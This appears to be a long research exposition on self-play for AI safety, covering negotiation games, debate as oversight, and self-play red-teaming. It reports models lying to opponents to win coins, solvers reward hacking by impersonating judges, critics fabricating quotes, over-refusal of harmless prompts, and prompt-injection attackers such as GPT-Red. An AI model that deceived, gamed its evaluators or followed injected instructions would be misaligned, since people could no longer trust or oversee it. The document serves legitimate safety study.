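In each round of their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. The players send each other one message, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to their request. The best joint plan is to be honest about the hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more,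 which averages 50 points a round for each player. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5.

The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to maximize its own score against it. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to pull ahead, and its score kept rising while its opponent's fell. In some conversations, Qwen claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and should get most of them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The average over three runs showed the same pattern, and a single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

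A model that believes scissors beat rock is making a reasoning error as well as being kind. Both opponents used a low reasoning setting, and they might have caught the lie with more reasoning. But a model didn't have to be more capable than its opponent to exploit this weakness.

Piche and colleagues also trained pairs of Qwen agents by self-play. When each agent learned from its own score, both became greedy. When each learned from the sum of the two scores, both became cooperative. A third group learned by a method called Advantage Alignment, which aims for cooperation with limits. The table gives their average points per round:

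| Agent | With a copy | With a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agent is nearly perfect with a copy of itself but the worst of the three with a greedy partner. Cooperating alone accounts for most of that loss. An agent that asked for all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand would average 25 points against a partner that always asks for ten. The cooperative agent got only 17.5, so it must also have asked for too little when it had the winning hand. It may have misread the messages of a partner that had trained separately, in which case mismatched conventions added to the loss from exploitation.

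Advantage Alignment changes how an agent learns from its actions. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the average for that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a high advantage more likely. If A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage at step t and A₂(t) is its partner's, Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

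The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently, with γ giving less weight to older steps. The agent learns to favour actions that help its partner when the sum is positive and actions that hurt its partner when it is negative. β sets the strength of this effect. The result resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

The agents also trained against earlier versions of themselves, but without the extra term in the formula, they all still became greedy. The method requires access to the partner's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

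When the researchers froze these agents and trained new ones to exploit them, the new agents learned to cooperate instead. As with game-playing programs, failing to find an exploit is only limited evidence that none exists. Resistance also isn't impressive by itself, because an agent that always asks for ten coins can't be exploited much either. These agents' achievement was resisting exploitation while earning 41.6 points with a copy. But in two of the eight training runs the agents turned greedy, and when the researchers tried the method on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed answers.

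The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of the cooperative agents, averaging 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. A test against copies would have hidden this too, because it would have shown only that the Advantage Alignment agents cooperate a little less well than the cooperative ones.

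## What can a debate between two copies of a model miss?

When two copies of a model debate each other and then swap sides, each wins half the time on average, as in any fair zero-sum game between copies. The *judge accuracy*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, can still be informative, since it might be 50% or 95%. But it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be if one debater were better than the other, or if both had made the same mistake.

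### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train for it by self-play. After training, the developer can use an agent's first answer without holding a debate.

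In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to assess the claim that the debate ends on, not everything about both places.

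In theory, a short debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge can only check one number at a time. If Bob disagrees, Alice has to split her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob disputes that one. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge can check that number, so Bob can't win if Alice's total is right.

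More generally, if H is the judge and x₀, x₁ and so on are the statements, Alice can defend her answer to a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debaters with a fast but limited judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The proof depends on optimal play, but if Bob is a copy of Alice and makes the same mistake in counting primes, he has no reason to object to her total.

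For questions without such a proof, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, there is hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play training will get close to one. Irving and colleagues also noted that the agents might become honest during training, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to the next version that lies.

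Proponents of debate compare it to Go, where a novice can see who is winning by watching two copies of AlphaZero finish the game. This method can fail. On the board described earlier, where Black can always win, a judge who watched KataGo play both sides would have wrongly favoured White 40% of the time.

### How researchers score debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotes they chose, which a program checked against the text. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

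These figures come from debates between copies. If α(D₁, D₂, J) is the accuracy of judge J when D₁ debates D₂, Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy for a debater D as

α(D, J) = α(D, D, J).

Judge accuracy was measured in debates between copies of the same debater, but persuasiveness was measured in a tournament of 20 debaters in which none faced its own copy. The debaters were four language models with various ways of selecting or revising their arguments. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and debates between their copies led to higher judge accuracy.

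Two other studies made the same division. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly. The trend was clearer when the judge couldn't see the source text than when the judge and debaters had the same information. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about short stories. Judge accuracy in debates between copies rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. The win rates came from debates with other saved versions of the same model, so even this cross-play involved only closely related models.

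One advantage of using copies is that the debaters are equally skilled. If a strong model always defended the correct answer against a weak one, the judge could do well just by picking the better debater. With copies, a judge who does better than chance must be benefiting from something else, such as the truth being easier to defend.

### When the better debater is wrong

A judge may do well when the debaters are equally skilled but badly when the more skilled one defends the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues' rating system can show how. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers, Eᶜ, and another for defending incorrect ones, Eᴵ. The Elo formula given earlier converts the difference between one debater's Eᶜ and the other's Eᴵ into the judge's chance of picking the correct answer.

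Suppose a weak debater is rated 50 when arguing for the correct answer and −50 when arguing for an incorrect one, while a strong debater is rated 300 and 150. These numbers are invented, but as in the study, both debaters do better when defending the truth, and the strong one has the larger advantage from doing so.

| Defends the correct answer | Defends the wrong answer | Rating gap | Judge accuracy |
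|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 100 | 64% |
| Strong | Strong | 150 | 70% |
| Strong | Weak | 350 | 88% |
| Weak | Strong | −100 | **36%** |

A test with copies fills in only the first two rows. The judge does better than chance in both, and the results suggest that it will do even better as debaters improve. But when the strong debater is wrong and the weak one is right, the judge does worse than chance. If the strong debater is equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge's average accuracy is 62%, lower than in either test with copies.

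The closest real evidence comes from Khan and colleagues' analysis of debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. The most common problem was that the debater with the correct answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. The debaters were copies of the same model, yet their equal overall ability didn't guarantee equally good arguments on every question. But the analysis covers only the judges' mistakes, so it doesn't show how often judges reached the right answer despite weak arguments for it.

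As Khan and colleagues point out, the models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. A model that is good at deception could have a smaller gap between its two ratings, or even a negative one. Measuring judge accuracy in debates between copies of that model would reveal the change, but tests of today's more honest models can't predict it.

### Mistakes that both copies share

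In all three studies, the researchers offered two answers, one of which was correct, so a debater had to defend the correct answer even if it would never have thought of it. Researchers can't assign a debater to defend the correct answer when nobody knows it in advance.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues came closer to this situation in what they call open debate. One debater defended the answer it would have chosen by itself, and its copy defended the alternative. The first debater's choice was correct for 84% of the questions in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. Judges spotted the wrong choices much more often than when a single model argued unopposed. But each question still had only two answers, so whenever the first debater chose wrongly, its copy had to defend the right one.

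In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this help. A model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second instance of the same model, the *critic*, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

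The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves rather than just summarizing the arguments.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
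| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges also checked less when they had a critic to listen to. Because these two differences occurred together, five pairings can't show which matters more. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose critics didn't help, so that ability doesn't explain why debate helped only some of them.

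The successful pairings show that a copy can be a useful critic. It reviews a finished solution instead of writing one, so it may notice an error that it would have made itself. But when the critics were wrong, they had usually approved an incorrect solution rather than invented a flaw. A judge who trusts the critic will miss these errors too. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judges' scores.

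A critic built on a different model may still share some of the first model's mistakes, because models' errors overlap even across companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same developer tended to make the same mistakes, and that larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

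A 2026 forecasting study found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies. If three equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + 2ρ)/3.

If three models' errors are independent, averaging their forecasts leaves 0.33 of a single model's error variance. With ρ = 0.77 it leaves 0.85, so the two extra models remove only 15% of the variance. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas a flaw in a program or a proof is present for a critic to find. Still, the result shows that using different models doesn't ensure independent errors.

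The judge can also share the debaters' blind spots. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge and debaters came from the same model family. A discussion of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*, suggests that the critic and judge might therefore miss the same errors. The researchers planned to test whether a critic from another family would raise different objections.

### Training one model to argue both sides

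The tests so far mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which they used debate as the source of reward to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. One shared policy played both roles, writing a solution as the solver and arguing against one as the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solver, and the critic's was 1 − r.

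The comparison solver trained with the same judge but no critic. It soon learned *reward hacking*, earning rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are assigned. It inserted text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the solver trained with the critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

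The peak itself was only a little higher. To put it on a scale, the researchers also trained a model with rewards based on the correct answers. The share of the performance gap that debate recovered was

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

The 77.3% ceiling comes from a single training run, and a ceiling one point higher or lower would change the result to about 37% or 57%. The lasting accuracy is the more important finding, as the researchers say. In a task without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse as training continues is valuable.

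But debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments, its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, though they also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default.

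Even with the limits, the critic didn't learn to be honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out missing steps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotes and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply largely offset the effect of weakening the judge, although the solver became more aggressive too.

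In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for judging solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A debater may therefore recognize the truth and still be unable to convince the judge.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, got a different combination of results from a similar design. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training, and it did better than a solver trained without a critic. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

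The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When each side had two turns, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

It may seem odd that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse, but the solver only needs correct solutions to earn more than incorrect ones on average. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right in only

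0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95% = 35%

of cases, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward. Judge accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how useful a debate is for training, in either direction. A judge with high accuracy could also teach bad habits if its few mistakes consistently reward the same trick.

Differences in design could explain why the DeepMind judge held up better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, which left the critic with few real errors to find. Wells and colleagues also let each turn run to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind limit. They blame the rules more than the models, because their critic spoke last and had no incentive to be honest. But both were also true of the DeepMind critic, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Wells and colleagues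 describe their results, which come from one random seed, as preliminary.

It is also unclear how much the critic has to train. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and critiques, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. In two of three task types, selecting solutions without a critic favoured ones that fooled the judge, and adding an ordinary critic reduced the problem. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made no significant difference, but with only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, by contrast, found in early experiments that a critic that didn't train was no better than no critic. Actual training may teach the solver tricks that work on many problems, which a fixed critic can't learn to expose.

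### The same debates, different judges

When two copies debate, accuracy also depends on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again.

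Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. Judges who instead questioned a single model arguing for one of the statements didn't improve. But the percentages correspond to about 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Since the judges began below 50%, some of the gain could also have come from people changing their minds at random.

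The results for AI judges were mixed. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, since at least one weaker model corrected some of its judgments. The stronger AI judges also had less room to improve than the human judges.

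All of these debates involved the same two copies, so the differences between judges can't be due to the debaters. A good result with one judge doesn't establish that the debaters would help another. The study also doesn't show how any of the judges would cope with unequal debaters. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy also rose, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting can correct mistakes that only some judges make, but not ones that nearly all of them share.

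### Does training make matched debaters the right test?

A supporter of debate could reply that unequal debaters don't matter, because the agents in Irving and colleagues' proposal train by self-play and so always face an equally capable opponent. A developer who runs both sides can keep them equal. Testing the judge's accuracy on debates between copies would then match the conditions in which debate is used.

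This is a good argument for testing copies, but it assumes that two copies are equally strong in both roles. The DeepMind critic had the same weights as the solver and still won almost every debate until the researchers limited its word count. One role may be easier, or the judge may have a bias that only one side can exploit. Learning one role can also interfere with learning the other when both roles share weights.

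Two copies of a model can also be equally strong without being at equilibrium. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only once the debaters have converged in training. Two untrained copies are equally matched, but so are two rock-paper-scissors players who always play rock, even though either could win by switching to paper. Training could also fail to converge without anyone noticing, for example if a model deliberately avoided exploring certain arguments.

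A steady win rate between copies can hide changes on both sides, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues played solvers and critics from different stages of training against one another. Both roles improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. But each version played only opponents from within 5% of its own point in training, so this check could miss a slow cycle like the one in the disc game. Playing the final critic against much earlier solvers, and the final solver against much earlier critics, would be more informative.

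Even if two debaters reached an equilibrium, it would be specific to the judge they trained with. If that judge prefers long or confident arguments, the best strategy may be to make them, and two copies that both do so will still look evenly matched. Debaters in equilibrium will argue honestly only if lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of that judge.

A stricter test, borrowed from work on exploitability, would freeze the judge and the debater defending the correct answer, then train a new opponent solely to win with the wrong one. The judge's accuracy against that opponent would be an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, since a better opponent might lower it further. Mismatched debates between existing models would take less work. Khan and colleagues' tournament needed only four matches per debater, and similar debates could fill in the missing rows of the table if the results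 were separated by whether the stronger debater defended the correct answer.

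## What happens when one model plays both attacker and defender?

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For language models, the attacker is often another model, which writes prompts to make its target break its rules. Researchers measure the attacker's *attack success rate*, the share of its attempts that work. Developers have usually collected successful attacks on a finished model, trained the model to resist them, and started again. If one model learns to attack and defend at the same time, there is no wait between rounds.

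When one model plays both attacker and defender, its attack success rate doesn't have to be 50%, because the two roles are unequal, but the rate is still ambiguous. If it falls from 40% to 10% during training, the model may have got better at defending or worse at attacking.

### The Self-RedTeam game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method they first released in 2025. A single language model plays both roles:

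1. The model receives a seed prompt and instructions to attack. Half the seeds are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. It rewrites the seed, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, answers the rewritten prompt.
4. A separate classifier decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
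5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text.

The main reward has two parts. The defender gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for making the right choice about whether to refuse, and loses f for the wrong one. The most common cases are:

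| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + f |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −h − f |
| Harmless | Helps safely | h + f |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − f |

The attacker receives the opposite amount, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Smaller rewards encourage both roles to use the required format and the attacker to keep the seed's original intent.

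### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simpler game, in which a reward between −1 and 1 covers both safety and helpfulness, and a refusal always earns 0. They show that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt earns at least 0, which counts as safe.

The defender can always refuse, so its average reward in equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt led to an average below 0, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, and the two roles wouldn't be in equilibrium. This guarantee therefore covers prompts the attacker never sends, as long as it could send them.

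"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model. The argument also limits only the *average* reward for each prompt. Suppose a defender answers one prompt helpfully 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.2, so an attacker gains nothing by using this prompt if another prompt holds the defender's average to 0. The defender can therefore be at equilibrium and still answer this prompt unsafely 40% of the time. The theorem rules this out only for a defender that always answers a given prompt the same way, but language models usually pick their words partly at random.

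Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. They use the theorem to justify training both roles together, not to prove that the resulting model is safe.

### Always refusing

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem also allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which no answer can earn more than 0. A defender that refuses everything then earns 0 and can't do better by answering. The attacker can't gain either, because every prompt leads to the same refusal, so the two are in equilibrium. A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers all others perfectly is also in equilibrium. A developer who knows only that training has reached an equilibrium therefore can't tell which of these defenders it has produced.

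The objection is correct for the theorem's game but not for the rewards in the table. If the defender always refused, the attacker would do best to send harmless prompts, and the defender could then gain 2f points each time by helping. So always refusing is not an equilibrium of that part of the training game.

Training didn't make the models refuse everything. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, complied with 96.3% of the harmless requests in one standard test, up from 95.6% before training. Excessive refusal is still a risk, though. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning, its compliance with harmless prompts written to look suspicious fell from 98% to 53%. With the full method it was 94%, but that method also included extra training on ordinary helpful answers, so private reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

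### Gains against other attackers

Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. It soon resisted nearly all the attacks in its training. It resisted more of them than the self-play defender did in its own training, but was usually less robust in outside tests. The table shows attack success rates against Qwen2.5-14B. The first four rows use fixed collections of prompts, and in the last two, an attacking system adapts to the model's answers.

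| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| PAIR | 21.8% | – | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming | 76% | – | 66% |

The improvement is smallest against X-Teaming, in which language-model agents plan attacks that span a whole conversation. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single prompt, so its defender never trained against multi-turn attacks.

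The reward model could have inflated some of these results if the defender had learned to score well on that classifier without becoming safer. But other models judged the PAIR and X-Teaming results, and the attack success rate fell there too.

Training one model in both roles also produced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, and found that the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

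### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues' second objection is that the attacker and defender share weights. Training follows a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a score fastest. When both roles use the same weights, an update that improves the attacker may also change the defender. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two sets of updates interfere with each other and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

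Write θ for the shared weights and E[r] for the defender's average reward. The two objectives are

J_D(θ) = E[r] and J_A(θ) = −E[r].

In the zero-sum part of the game, the attacker's and defender's expected rewards add up to zero whatever the model's weights are, so their full gradients do too. If training followed both full gradients equally, the updates would cancel exactly and the model would learn nothing from that part of the game.

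Practice avoids this by updating each role only through the text it wrote. If y is the attack, z is the defender's answer and π is the model's probability of writing a text, the contributions from one game are

attacker: −r ∇log π(y)
defender: r ∇log π(z | y).

These don't generally cancel, because they concern different texts. The defender's full gradient would also contain r ∇log π(y), which makes the model more likely to write attacks it can resist. Leaving that term out stops the defender from improving its score by making the attacker weaker.

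La Malfa and colleagues equate the sum of these separate contributions with the sum of the gradients of J_D and J_A, but that second sum is zero. Their formula describes a practical training update, but it doesn't establish how much the roles interfere. The model gets different instructions in each role, and a large network may be able to learn two quite different behaviours. La Malfa and colleagues also note that a failed attack becomes less likely after the next update. The same is true of an attacker with its own weights, and it is how an attacker should learn.

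Measurements suggest that the conflict exists but is small. In October 2026, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues) calculated both roles' gradients for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Two of its authors also worked on Self-RedTeam. The paper compared the gradients by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On harmful prompts, the average similarity was −0.010, and the similarity was negative in 66% of games, too often to be chance.

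If a and b are two updates of equal length, the squared length of their sum is

|a + b|² = 2|a|² (1 + cosine).

A cosine of −0.010 therefore makes it about 1% smaller than if the updates were unrelated. The measured average reduction was 0.9%. The conflict was about six times as large when the reward depended only on the final outcome as when it also gave credit during the conversation.

These figures come from one model, with its original, untrained version playing both roles. Small conflicts might accumulate over a long training run, and a smaller model might have less capacity to keep the roles separate. But the researchers also calculated the gradients the shared weights would have when a trained attacker played a trained defender, and the average was only −0.005. A conflict this small seems unlikely to ruin the model's performance in either role.

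### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose an alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains two *adapters* (small sets of additional weights), one for attacking and one for defending. Updates to one adapter can't directly change the other. Together, the adapters add about 1% to 3% to the model's size.

In a cross-play test on 100 prompts, attackers with separate adapters succeeded against shared-weight defenders in 17% of attempts at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion. In the reverse pairing, shared-weight attackers succeeded in 6% of attempts at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defenders are much more permissive, but the gap could also come from the attackers. They had tested both kinds of attacker against the original model too:

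| Attacker | Size | Against the original model | Against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Shared weights | 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | 7B | 24% | 18% |
| Shared weights | 7B | 9% | 6% |

Against the same target, the attackers with separate adapters were about twice as successful as the shared-weight attackers, or more. Compared with the original model, the shared-weight defenders cut their opponents' success by 51% at the smaller size and 25% at the larger one, while the defenders with separate adapters cut their own opponents' success by 67% and 33%. With only 100 prompts, these reductions are too uncertain to rank the defenders, especially at 7 billion parameters, and the stronger attackers explain most of the gap between the two setups.

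On fixed benchmarks, separate adapters clearly did better than shared weights only in the smallest model, where they led on eight of nine safety measures, including two that check for excessive refusal. At 14 billion parameters, the shared-weight model did better on five of the nine and tied on one. This may be because a larger model can learn both roles without much interference between them.

Another possible reason, unrelated to the roles, is that Self-RedTeam changes all of a model's weights, which can damage its other abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with adapters. Comparing separate adapters for the two roles with one shared adapter would isolate the effect of sharing.

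### Finding out which side improved

*Reflections and Fragments* applies the adapter method to attacks that spread a harmful aim over several requests, each of which looks innocent by itself. The researchers then tested the original and trained versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in all four pairings, with 1,040 harmful goals per pairing:

| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Original attacker** | **18.6%** | 8.2% |
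| **Trained attacker** | 23.5% | **10.9%** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows only that attacks succeed less often after training, but the other cells show that the attacker and defender both improved. The trained defender also refused 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.1%.

Almost half of the goals had appeared in training, and every attacker in the grid used the same general approach. A harder test used Crescendo, which gradually escalates a conversation instead of splitting up the request. Crescendo succeeded against the original Qwen model in 28% of conversations and against the trained defender in 27%, even though training had more than halved the success rate of familiar attacks. Gemma 4 did improve, with Crescendo's success rate falling from 73% to 61%.

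Giving the attacker and defender separate adapters doesn't guarantee that the attacker will find an unfamiliar approach. Both still rely on the same frozen model and may share its blind spots, much as a model and its critic can make the same mistake in a debate.

### One attacker against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, is a single attacker trained against a varied population of defenders, similar to the leagues used for games. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models. The paper calls the method self-play, but the attacker and defenders are separate models.

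GPT-Red specializes in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses text or images to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. The text may be in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender several times before submitting a final version. In these tasks, the defender earns its reward by both resisting the attack and completing its original job, so refusing to do anything doesn't earn the reward.

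In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once one attack works, the attacker has little incentive to look for others. Different defenders resist different attacks, so an attacker facing many of them has to find each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the single-defender runs, but they also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

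They also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of a run to check for the forgetting that can affect self-play training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

GPT-Red also worked against targets outside its training. Some of its attacks succeeded against versions of GPT that it hadn't trained against. When GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten new tasks, GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it found more successful attacks than the human participants had.

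OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in less than 4% of attempts. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test, when the attacks or tasks had been deliberately left out of its training. These held-out attacks included the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks.

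The sub-4% figure is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The human attacks were also written for older models. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train GPT-Red further against it, as with KataGo's defences.

### How attackers lose variety

Even an attacker whose opponent keeps learning can become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied this in November 2026 with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a smaller, separate defender, Phi-4-mini. Tava represented each attack as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured the average distance between attacks written for the same task. The table gives this distance as a share of its value before training:

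| Training | After 12 rounds of attacker training | After 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 0.891 | 0.552 |
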